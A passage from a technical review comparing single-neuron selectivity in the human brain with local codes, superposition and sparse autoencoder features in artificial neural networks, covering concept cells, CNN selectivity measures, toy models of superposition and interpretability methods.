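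*Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2025) reports graded responses that varied with similarity in meaning, with the steepest tuning curves in the hippocampus. The researchers analysed spikes as they occurred and chose new stimuli similar in meaning to those that had already produced a response. This method is better than showing a fixed set of pictures because it tests the stimuli most likely to produce further responses. The result is evidence against all-or-none coding, but graded responses are compatible with the kind of local code that Bowers described.

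Researchers also disagree about what kind of similarity matters. One study attributes some of these responses to shared visual features. In their review *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) point out that the study showed each stimulus only once and set the threshold for a response at just two standard deviations above baseline, so many of the responses could be false positives. The responses also came 438 milliseconds after the stimulus, which they consider too late for visual perception.

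As a counterexample, Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both appeared in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. They interpret this as an association the patient had learned. This is only one neuron, however, and they acknowledge that responses may correlate with visual features even if the meaning of the stimuli determines the responses.

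A grandmother cell should also respond to its person in any situation. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, report that context did not change the neurons' responses. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found that largely separate groups of neurons represent an item and its context, and that only 50 neurons responded to specific combinations of the two. Remembering an item in its context would then depend on several neurons being active together, even if some of them are highly selective.

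Concept cells also seem to work together after learning. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded from 1,433 neurons in patients who learned a story about specific concepts. Neurons representing these concepts became active together again during deep sleep, but not in the order the concepts appeared in the story.

Other recordings suggest that broader information, such as the category of an image, is spread across many neurons. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) analysed 721 neurons from 24 people and found that information about five visual categories was distributed across the population. *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity* reaches a similar conclusion about how neurons represent the meaning of film scenes. Both results are compatible with highly selective neurons, because a population can carry information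 about broad categories while some of its neurons respond only to particular people.

### Local codes in small networks

Researchers can avoid the problem of untested stimuli in a small artificial network. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) to sort patterns of 500 binary digits into ten classes. They recorded every hidden unit's activation for every training pattern. They called a unit local if its activations for one class did not overlap with its activations for any other class.

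Usually, between 0% and 10% of the hidden units were local. Some were off for one class and on for all the others, which would waste energy in a brain.

Local units were more common when the members of a class were more similar to each other. They became rare when the output layer had one unit for each class, as in most image classifiers. Gale and colleagues suggest that a network has less need to learn local units if they are already built into its output layer. If so, the last hidden layer of a classifier may be a poor place to look for them.

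Dropout also increased the number of local units, from an average of 18 per network without dropout to 74 with 90% dropout, although the usual rates of 20% to 50% had little effect. There were only ten classes, so the 74 local units must include many duplicates. When dropout switches off 20% of units, a fully distributed code loses some information about every class. A local unit is unaffected 80% of the time, and its duplicates preserve the information when it is off.

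Bowers and his colleagues had previously studied recurrent networks, which feed some of their activity back into themselves and so can retain earlier inputs. Networks that learned to recall a series of words developed units that responded to only one letter or word, while networks that learned words or letters one at a time did not. This would be expected if local codes help keep several things distinct, but the networks were very small.

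### Measuring selectivity in image classifiers

Larger image classifiers have many units that seem to respond to one kind of object, but the number depends on how researchers measure selectivity. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures on AlexNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN) from 2012. They recorded the activations of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers for the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly.

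One common measure, precision, is based on the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. If 50 of the top 60 show lamps, the unit has a precision of 0.83. An earlier study by Zhou and colleagues called units with a precision above 0.75 object detectors. Another measure, class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), uses the average activation for photographs of one class, μ_A, and for all other photographs, μ_other:

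CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

A score of 0.9 means that the unit's average activation is 19 times as high for the class as for everything else. But if the unit is usually inactive, μ_other can be very low even when thousands of photographs from other classes activate it strongly.

Neither measure shows how well a unit would work as a detector, so Gale and colleagues also calculated recall, the share of a class's photographs that activate the unit above a threshold. Informedness is recall minus the share of all other photographs that activate the unit above the same threshold. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that is no better than chance.

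The table shows how these measures rate one AlexNet unit that appears to detect monarch butterflies.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What share of the top 60 photographs show monarchs? | 98% |
| What is the unit's CCMAS? | 0.92 |
| What share of all monarch photographs are in the top 60? | 5% |
| What share of monarch photographs produce no activation at all? | 5.8% |
| What is the highest informedness at any threshold? | 0.82 |
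| Do all monarchs activate the unit more than everything else does? | No |

At the threshold that gives the highest informedness, nearly all the photographs that activate the unit show something other than a monarch, mainly because only about 1 in 580 photographs shows one. If all 1,241 monarch photographs and 10% of the others exceeded a threshold, the others would number about 72,000. A photograph above that threshold would still be about ten times as likely to show a monarch as one chosen at random. Such a unit can therefore be useful in combination with others, even though it is a poor detector by itself.

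The results for other units were similar. In one layer, 1,487 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but no unit in any of the three layers met the strict test for a local code. Gale and colleagues also examined units that an earlier study had identified as bus detectors in two newer networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. On average, buses activated these units more than other objects did, but the activations for buses and other objects overlapped a lot.

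Researchers also generate images that activate a unit as strongly as possible, then look for a recognisable object in them. Gale and colleagues showed such images to volunteers. Only about 4% of units in one hidden layer and 3% in another had images in which at least 80% of viewers saw an object, compared with 59% of output units. Even when viewers agreed on the object, it often did not match the class of the photograph that activated the hidden unit most strongly.

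These tests compare units' responses with the object classes in a data set. A unit might respond reliably to an orange-and-black pattern and still fail as a monarch detector, because some monarchs don't show the pattern and some other objects do. The results are therefore strong evidence against object detectors in these layers, but weaker evidence against units with one consistent meaning.

### Removing selective units

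A highly selective unit may also contribute little to a network's performance. Researchers can test this by ablating the unit, for example by fixing its activation at zero, and measuring how many more errors the network makes. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that units with high CCMAS scores were not especially important to image classifiers, and warned that methods focusing on such units could be misleading.

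However, overall accuracy can hide a unit's role. If a network has 1,000 equally common classes, losing the ability to recognise one of them lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A later ablation study by Zhou and colleagues found that removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the corresponding class more than recognition of other classes. Redundancy can also hide a unit's role, because removing one of two duplicates may have little effect.

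Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested selectivity more directly in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They added a term to the training loss that either encouraged or discouraged units from responding more strongly to some classes than others. Networks could lose much of their selectivity with little or no loss of accuracy, and sometimes accuracy improved. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy. Ordinary training therefore produces more selectivity than these networks need. This result applies to selectivity for whole classes, not for simpler features such as edges or textures.

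### Looking for dedicated units in language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for features in language models with probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's activations. Each probe was limited to k units. If a probe with k = 1 reliably identifies French text, the model may have a unit dedicated to French. If only probes with a much larger k succeed, the information is more widely distributed.

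The choice of texts affects what a probe finds. A probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from random words may only have found a unit that responds to people. If the comparison is between politicians and other people, the unit might respond to anything political. A unit's errors can also help show what it represents. A unit active for all French text but also for much else may have several meanings or one broader meaning. If a unit is active only for French but misses most of it, it may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns.

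The researchers tested more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. In the middle layers, single units seemed to represent broad properties, such as whether a text was Python code. In the early layers, many units responded to various unrelated words and phrases. For example, the models represented "social security" through a combination of such units.

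Features used fewer units on average in larger models. As models grew, some features acquired a dedicated unit, some split into more specific features, and others barely changed. Gurnee and colleagues caution that they cannot establish that any unit has only one meaning. Researchers can record every activation in a language model but cannot test every possible text, so the problem that Waydo and colleagues identified in the brain also applies to language models.

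### A search in a model for tables

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looks for selective units in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The model used records of emergency patients to predict outcomes such as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. The concepts a unit could be selective for were groups of medical diagnoses.

For each concept, they ranked the model's 2,304 units by how much information their activations carried about it. A unit's surprisal for a concept is −ln q, where q is the share of units that rank at least as high. Its selectivity for the concept is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts. A unit has a selectivity of 1 if it ranks high for one concept and last for all the others.

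The highest selectivity was 0.73, and Knauer and Rodner report finding no grandmother cells. For each of four prediction tasks, they chose the unit and concept with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity, and the result was statistically significant in two tasks. The significance test assumes that the scores of different units and concepts are independent, which is unlikely in a layered network with overlapping diagnoses.

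The scores also depend on how many concepts the researchers include. If a unit ranks first for one concept and exactly in the middle for all the others, its selectivity is 0.69 with five other concepts but only 0.36 with 20. And because the measure uses ranks, a unit can come first for a concept while carrying very little information about it. Knauer and Rodner note a more general obstacle to finding one unit for each concept. A network that represents more independent concepts than it has units cannot give each one a direction at right angles to all the others.

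## Representing more features than there are units

A layer with 100 units can have at most 100 directions at right angles to one another, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use such directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. These features interfere, because activity along one direction looks like weak activity along others. But if features are sparse, two that interfere are rarely present together, and the benefit of representing more features can outweigh the errors.

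*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks trained by gradient descent can represent more features than they have units. The researchers chose the features in their artificial data, so they knew exactly what there was to represent.

### The toy model

The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, and otherwise equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

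h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. The network reads the features back out with the same matrix, transposed, and the bias b shifts each output up or down. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over features and inputs

If only feature j is present, with a value of 1, the output for feature i is Wᵢ · Wⱼ before the bias and ReLU. Any overlap between two directions therefore appears as false activity. ReLU removes this activity if it is negative, and a negative bias can also remove small positive amounts.

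The simplest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network could give the dimension to one feature and ignore the other (W = [1, 0]), or it could represent both in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]), so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is present, the second option recovers it perfectly, because the other output is negative and ReLU sets it to zero, but if both are present, they partly cancel.

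Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present. Ignoring a feature produces an average error of p/3 − p²/4, while sharing the dimension produces p²/3. Sharing is better if p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.05 it reduces the error by a factor of 19. A less important feature has to be rarer for sharing to be better. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, p must be below 0.16.

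Two features can share a unit only if the network has a nonlinearity such as ReLU. In a linear network with W = [1, −1], setting the first feature to 1 would produce −1 in the second output, an error as large as the feature itself. Elhage and colleagues show that a linear network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

They also trained networks with five dimensions on 20 features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always present, the networks represented the five most important at right angles and ignored the rest, much as principal component analysis keeps the strongest components. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, at first by pairing less important features in opposite directions. When two features always occurred together and a network had room for only one, it represented their sum, which is their first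 principal component.

### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, the best arrangement in two dimensions is a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The table shows the outputs when the directions have length 1, there is no bias and every feature present has a value of 1.

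| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the errors are modest. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the strongest output is for feature 2, which is absent. Bowers and others raised the same ambiguity about distributed codes in the brain. The network can tolerate this ambiguity at p = 0.05, because only 2% of inputs contain two or more features, but at p = 0.5, 81% of inputs would.

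The trained network reduces the false outputs of 0.31 with a slight negative bias, and lengthens the directions to compensate. A bias of −0.45 and a squared length of 1.45 would remove these outputs and still return a value of 1 as 1. But these settings would return 0.5 as 0.28, so the best bias is a compromise.

Elhage and colleagues define the share of a dimension that each feature gets as:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)², where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1

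For the pentagon, this share is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5, as expected for five features in two dimensions. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few values, including 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/3 (triangles) and 3/4 (tetrahedra). *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that features must separate into groups like these if the network uses its full capacity. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such neat geometry is partly specific to the toy model.

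How often a feature occurs also affects its share. When one feature of the pentagon became more common, the other directions moved away from it. When one became much rarer, the network dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. This resembles efficient codes that devote more resources to common stimuli, although the network minimises a weighted error rather than maximising information.

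### Overlap in higher dimensions

With more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known lower bound on the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, among N directions in m dimensions:

largest overlap ≥ √[(N − m) / (m(N − 1))]

For 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions, the bound is √(900/99,900) ≈ 0.095. With 10,000 directions, it rises only to 0.0995. Some arrangements may not reach the bound, and none can when N exceeds m(m + 1)/2, which is 5,050 here. Random directions have a typical overlap of about 0.1, but among 1,000 of them, a few pairs will usually overlap by more than 0.4.

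Small overlaps still add up when many features are active at once. If each overlap is 0.095 and the signs are random, k other active features of equal strength add interference of about 0.095√k to each output. The interference is about 0.3 for ten features and 0.95 for 100, which is nearly as strong as a feature itself. The number of active features therefore matters more than the total number. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) accordingly studies the case with far fewer active features than units, and far fewer units than features.

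### Recovering sparse causes from few measurements

It is normally impossible to work out 1,000 unknown numbers from 100 measurements, because infinitely many combinations would fit. It can become possible when most of the unknowns are zero, and compressed sensing is the mathematics of when this works.

In the pentagon, for example, the two hidden numbers define a point in the plane. If only one feature is present, the point lies along one of the five directions, which identifies the feature and its strength. If two features can be present, many different pairs could produce the same point.

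More generally, two different inputs with at most k features each can produce the same measurements only if their difference, which has at most 2k nonzero entries, produces measurements of zero. The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no such difference exists, so different inputs with up to k features always produce different measurements. Any two directions of the pentagon are linearly independent but any three are not, so its spark is 3 and it guarantees recovery only for k = 1.

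The spark condition guarantees a unique answer, but not a practical way to find it. One method is to look for the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, the same penalty that sparse coding uses. As Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) explain in *From superposition to sparse codes*, recovery is then likely to succeed if the number of measurements M is greater than some constant times:

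K log(N/K), where K of the N possible causes are active

Leaving out the constant, this is about 26 measurements for five active causes out of 1,000, and 150 for 50 active causes.

These results also limit superposition, because the toy model reads out features with a single matrix multiplication and ReLU, which is less powerful than a full recovery algorithm. If each of n features is present with probability p, Elhage and colleagues find that the number of dimensions m must be at least a constant times np log(1/p). Ignoring the constant, each dimension could hold about 22 features at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001. For any fixed p, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, even though the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially.

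Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known. Someone studying a trained network has only its activations and must learn the directions too, as Olshausen and Field's algorithm does for images. Sparse autoencoders are a faster way to attempt this.

### Expansion in the cortex and packing in networks

In the sparse coding account, V1 expands the signal it receives across a large number of neurons, only a few of which are active at once. Superposition does the opposite, packing many sparse features into fewer, frequently active dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers therefore use sparse coding in reverse. These researchers look for a sparse code hidden in the units' combined activity, whereas neuroscientists treat the neurons themselves as the sparse code.

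Both accounts assume that the causes are sparse, but they predict different things about single units. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features, each present in 1% of inputs. The table compares a code with one unit per feature and a code that spreads each feature over 100 shared units.

| | Expanded code, 1,000 units | Packed code, 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Active units for a typical input | about 10 | nearly all |
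| Features that affect one unit | 1 | most of them |
| Effect of removing one unit | the network loses one feature | all features become slightly less accurate |
| Interference between features | none | whenever several are present |

A neuroscientist would therefore find selective, mostly silent units in the expanded code and unselective, frequently active units in the packed code, even though both codes represent the same features.

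Real codes can fall between these extremes. When Elhage and colleagues added ReLU to the hidden units, the features tended to line up with individual units. When features were common, many units represented one feature each. As features became rarer, more units represented several, and some networks contained both kinds of unit. The brain might also use both strategies. One hypothesis is that a brain area computes with a sparse code, then compresses the result to send it to other areas along a limited number of nerve fibres.

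Packing is better when units are scarce, whereas expansion is better when each active unit uses a lot of energy or computation. Elhage and colleagues consider a network that uses computing power only for its active units. Splitting a shared unit into one unit per feature would then require little or no extra computation, and their preliminary comparisons suggest that superposition would no longer be the best solution. They therefore expect less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which skip many inactive units.

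### Other causes of polysemantic units

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. If a layer represents more features than it has units, some units must be polysemantic. But Gurnee and colleagues stress that a layer can have polysemantic units without representing more features than it has units. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues that researchers should keep the observation that units are polysemantic separate from this one explanation for it.

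The simplest alternative to superposition is a rotated code, such as one in which two units encode the scaled sum and difference of two features. Both units respond to both features, but the features' directions are at right angles, so a change of axes recovers them perfectly. This is impossible for features in superposition, because there are more features than axes.

A calculation may also require units that respond to more than one feature. A network can multiply two numbers using the identity xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]. Its units would approximate the two squares, so each would respond to both x and y, even though there are only two features to represent. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a proof that random starting weights can also make some units polysemantic, even when there are more units than features.

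Some units only appear to be polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined units in language models that were active for different senses of the same word, such as the two meanings of "bank". Most responded to the word itself, whatever its meaning. A standard measure would count these units as evidence of superposition, although each may represent only one feature, the word's form.

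Mixed selectivity, neuroscientists' term for responses to combinations of variables, also differs from superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the proposed benefit of mixed selectivity is to increase the number of dimensions in which a population's activity varies, not to fit more features into a fixed number of units. It also warns that finding a feature's direction with a probe doesn't establish superposition, because there might still be fewer features than dimensions.

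Features do not always share dimensions, even when there are more features than dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a toy model with a different activation function. In this model, many features either got a whole dimension or were not represented. Features shared dimensions only when a small increase in capacity would have reduced the loss by the same amount for each of them.

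### When one unit should represent one feature

Grandmother cells and superposition may both be optimal under different conditions. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, try to work out what these conditions are for networks that learn to classify. They suppose that n hidden causes, z, produce each input through a nonlinear function that loses no information. The probability of each label y depends on the causes as follows:

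p(y|z) = softmax(W*z)

The network converts the input into m activations, h(z), and predicts the labels with softmax(Uh(z)), where U is a matrix of learned weights. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The rank of W*, n′, is the number of independent combinations of causes that affect the labels. Zhou and Klindt prove four theorems about networks that reach the lowest possible loss.

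| Number of units | Main further assumptions | Best code |
|---|---|---|
| m ≥ n′ | none | linear in the causes, apart from activity that doesn't affect the predictions |
| m < n′ | causes vary continuously in every direction | usually nonlinear |
| m = n = n′ | causes and activations are never negative; the network uses as little energy as possible | one cause per unit |
| m ≥ n′ | at most k causes are active; the spark is greater than 2k | linear mixtures from which sparse recovery can find every cause |

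The linear result follows from comparing two labels, y and y′. With enough units, the network can match the true probabilities exactly. The logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities must then also match:

(u_y − u_y′) · h(z) = (w_y − w_y′) · z

Here u and w are the rows of U and W* for each label. The right side is linear in z, so the part of h that affects the predictions must be linear too.

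If there are too few units, a linear code has to ignore at least one combination of causes that affects the labels. A nonlinear code can reduce the loss by changing its response to only some inputs. This is consistent with the toy model, where a linear code represents more features than there are dimensions. The proof assumes that all the causes can vary continuously at once, which rules out strictly sparse causes. The toy model's encoder was also linear by design.

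The theorem that each unit represents one cause depends on energy, which Zhou and Klindt measure as the average squared activation. Suppose two independent causes each have an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A unit that represents one of them has a variance of 1 and an average squared activation of 2. A unit that represents (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance but an average squared activation of 3, because mixing raises its mean. The difference (z₁ − z₂)/√2 would use less energy than either, but it is often negative, and the theorem applies only to nonnegative activations. So if the variance is fixed, the code that uses the least energy has no mixing, and Zhou and Klindt conclude that selectivity is the efficient code under these conditions.

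In the sparse recovery theorem, the labels depend on the causes only through n′ mixtures, so the network can have enough units for its task but fewer units than there are causes. It then preserves exactly the distinctions that the mixtures preserve, so if the mixtures keep every sparse combination of causes distinct, the network does too. The network packs the causes into fewer units because its task depends only on the mixtures, whereas the toy model packs features together because it has too few units to give each feature its own.

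Zhou and Klindt tested the theorems on artificial data. With eight relevant dimensions, a nonlinear encoder outperformed a linear one when there were fewer than eight units, and the two did equally well with eight or more. For sparse recovery, they used 16 causes and eight units. A method given the mixing matrix recovered the causes almost perfectly, while ordinary linear regression explained only about half their variance. A method that had to learn the dictionary reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true causes when one was active at a time, and did notably worse with two or three. Learning the dictionary therefore remains difficult, even though the theorem guarantees that the units contain the information about the causes.

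Single units also aligned with single causes, but not reliably. With five causes and five ReLU units, only three of ten training runs reached an average correlation of 0.9 within a million steps. With enough weight decay, which acts as an energy penalty, all ten did. Aligned units also appeared in a network whose activations could be negative, so non-negative activations aren't strictly necessary. The sign of the causes mattered much more. When each cause was as likely to be negative as positive, the correlation fell to 0.05.

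Real networks only partly meet these assumptions. The theorem about single units requires exactly as many units as causes, and nobody knows how many causes photographs or texts have. It also assumes that classes are equally common and causes equally variable, although the result held in simulations with moderate differences in variability when the output layer had bias terms. ReLU layers meet the condition that activations can't be negative, but the gated units in most current language models don't. All four theorems describe the lowest possible loss, which training may never reach. They are more useful for explaining why selective and mixed units could each arise than for predicting what a particular layer will contain.

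### Evidence from trained networks and the brain

Zhou and Klindt reasoned that if units in different networks recover the same causes, the most interpretable units in one network should have close counterparts in others. They found this pattern in all 12 comparisons among four image networks and, more weakly, among three small language models. In the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations were positive but not statistically significant (0.16 and 0.14). The test is indirect because units might be both interpretable and common across networks for other reasons, such as responding to simple patterns.

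Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for superposition by comparing units with other directions in activation space. They scored each direction by the similarity of its five most activating images, as measured by a separate image network. In early layers, this measure agreed moderately well with people's choices.

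In a ResNet layer with 256 units, the researchers grouped images with similar activations into 256 clusters and used the clusters to define directions. These directions had higher interpretability scores on average than single units. Adding the activity of two units usually lowered the score, but a good number of pairs were more interpretable together than either unit alone. The researchers found a similar advantage for clusters in recordings from macaque visual cortex and in brain scans of one person. The directions also carried over better than single measurement points across people and scanning sessions.

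These results suggest that single units are often not the best way to divide up a layer's activity. They are weaker evidence of superposition, because a rotated code could also produce 256 good directions in a 256-dimensional space. Using 512 clusters gave similar scores, but different clusters don't necessarily represent different features. Clusters also scored higher than units in untrained networks, so at least some of the advantage doesn't depend on learning.

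Liu and colleagues studied the question through scaling, the tendency of larger language models to make smaller errors. In their version of the toy model, the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, and weight decay controls the amount of superposition. With strong weight decay, a network with m dimensions represents only about m features, so its loss depends on the total frequency of the features it ignores. That total falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1) if α is greater than 1.

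With weak or negative weight decay, the network represents nearly all the features and the loss comes from interference. The average squared overlap between directions is about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, so doubling m should halve the loss. This held for a range of frequency distributions, though the loss fell faster when a few features were much more common than the rest.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, treating each token as a feature. A language model scores each possible next token using a vector for that token. The average squared overlap between these vectors was roughly 1/m, where m is the width of the model. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the toy model's prediction.

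The match supports superposition as a possible cause of scaling but doesn't test this directly. These models have tens of thousands of tokens and far fewer dimensions, so the token vectors have to overlap, and random vectors would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Wider models also tend to be deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss comes from how the layers process text. Tokens are also only a stand-in for features, and the overlaps between their vectors don't show how many abstract features the hidden layers represent or whether those features share dimensions in the same way.

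## Sparse autoencoders as sparse coding of network activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies Olshausen and Field's approach to a network's activations instead of photographs. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one feature that people can recognise.

### From image patches to activation vectors

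An SAE is a small network with two parts. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of coefficients f, and a decoder uses the coefficients to rebuild the vector:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary vectors, and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many coefficients to zero. Researchers call each dictionary vector, together with the encoder weights that detect it, a latent. A latent is active when its coefficient is above zero. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the main quantity that training minimises as:

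|x − x̂|² + λS(f)

This is the cost function of the 1996 image model in different notation, with S as the penalty on activity, but the two methods differ in other ways.

| | Image model of 1996 | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Data | whitened patches of photographs | activation vectors from a layer of a network |
| Dictionary | 192 vectors | often tens of thousands of vectors |
| Coefficients | positive or negative | zero or positive |
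| How it finds the coefficients | repeated adjustment for each patch | one pass through the encoder |
| Usual test of success | resemblance to simple cells in V1 | whether people can tell what a latent responds to |

Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, describe sparse coding as a search for the coefficients inside a search for the dictionary. An SAE's encoder replaces the inner search with one set of learned weights that it applies to every input. This saves a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Leask and colleagues, for example, trained each of their SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small on 300 million tokens.

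The change in how researchers judge success matters at least as much. Olshausen and Field could compare their dictionary with cells that neuroscientists had already recorded. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers look for what the texts that activate a latent most strongly have in common. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the usual way to automate this. One language model writes a description of the latent from examples, and another uses only that description to predict when the latent will be active on new text. If the predictions are accurate, the latent counts as interpretable.

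### Ways to keep the code sparse

The earliest SAEs for language models use ReLU and penalise the sum of the coefficients, as sparse coding does with the penalty |a|. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active latents, known as L0, but this number changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Penalising the sum has the side effect of shrinking every active coefficient, as in the earlier two-pixel example, where a coefficient fell from 1 to 0.9. The dictionary vectors also need a limit on their length, as in the 1996 model, so researchers fix it at 1.

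Leask and colleagues describe three newer designs that avoid shrinkage:

- TopK keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each input and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, but it usually needs an extra term in the loss to revive latents that have stopped responding to anything.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest outputs across a whole batch of inputs, so that k is only an average. After training, it uses a fixed threshold instead.
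- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves any output above the threshold unchanged. Researchers can't set L0 directly and have to try several penalty strengths.

Suppose the encoder outputs 3, 2, 1.5 and 0.2 for four latents on one input, and 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 on another. TopK with k = 2 keeps 3 and 2 for the first input and 0.9 and 0.3 for the second. BatchTopK with the same average of two active latents per input keeps the four largest values across both inputs, so the first input gets three active latents and the second gets one. JumpReLU would keep the same four values if every threshold were 0.5.

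### What a single pass misses

The two-pixel example also shows what an SAE can lose by skipping the search for coefficients. The dictionary vectors in that example were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.866). Suppose each input is one of these vectors multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, sparse coding identifies the right vector whenever the strength is above 0.1, because it chooses the coefficients together, and using one vector reduces the need for the others.

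ReLU latents do not compete in this way. Each is active for every input on one side of a straight line and inactive on the other. A latent for the third vector must be inactive at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and everywhere in the triangle between those points and the origin. At strength s, the third vector is the point (0.5s, 0.866s), which lies inside that triangle unless s is above 0.73. For weaker inputs, the latent must either fail to respond to its own vector or sometimes respond to the others, whatever the encoder weights.

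Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They define a concept as a set of inputs. One ReLU latent can separate a concept from all other inputs only if the convex hull of the concept (the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains it) doesn't touch the convex hull of all the other inputs.

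TopK restores some of the competition. With k = 1, it picks the right vector in the example at any strength, because that vector always has the highest score. But when several features are present, a latent that should be active can drop out because overlapping latents score higher. The example exaggerates the problem, since layers with hundreds of dimensions allow much smaller overlaps.

### Features in language and vision models

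SAEs can reconstruct activations fairly accurately from few latents. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, of which an average of 35 to 44 were active per token. Replacing the layer's activations with the smallest SAE's reconstruction preserved 91.5% of the performance that zeroing the activations would have removed, and using the largest SAE's preserved 98%. However, accurate reconstruction doesn't establish that the latents are the right ones.

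Many latents seem to have a clear meaning. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found one that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One of the researchers rated 162 features and found those from the SAE much easier to interpret than single units. In another early study, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE latents were less polysemantic than principal components or the directions that independent component analysis finds, especially in a model's earlier layers. Independent component analysis learns edge detectors from photographs about as well as sparse coding does, so the latents' advantage here is some evidence that an overcomplete dictionary helps with language.

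Researchers can judge SAEs trained on vision models by the older test of comparing them with the brain. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained SAEs on every layer of six image networks and compared the latents with brain scans of eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs. For each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue), they found the latent whose responses to the photographs were most similar to the voxel's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best match was 0.76 and the average was about 0.24. The latents that best matched brain areas for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food responded to the same categories as those areas.

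The average is modest but not negligible, given that a conventional model trained to predict the scans reached about 0.34. The match could still reflect information that the image networks already represented. If so, a single unit or another direction might match a voxel just as well.

### Can people interpret directions better than units?

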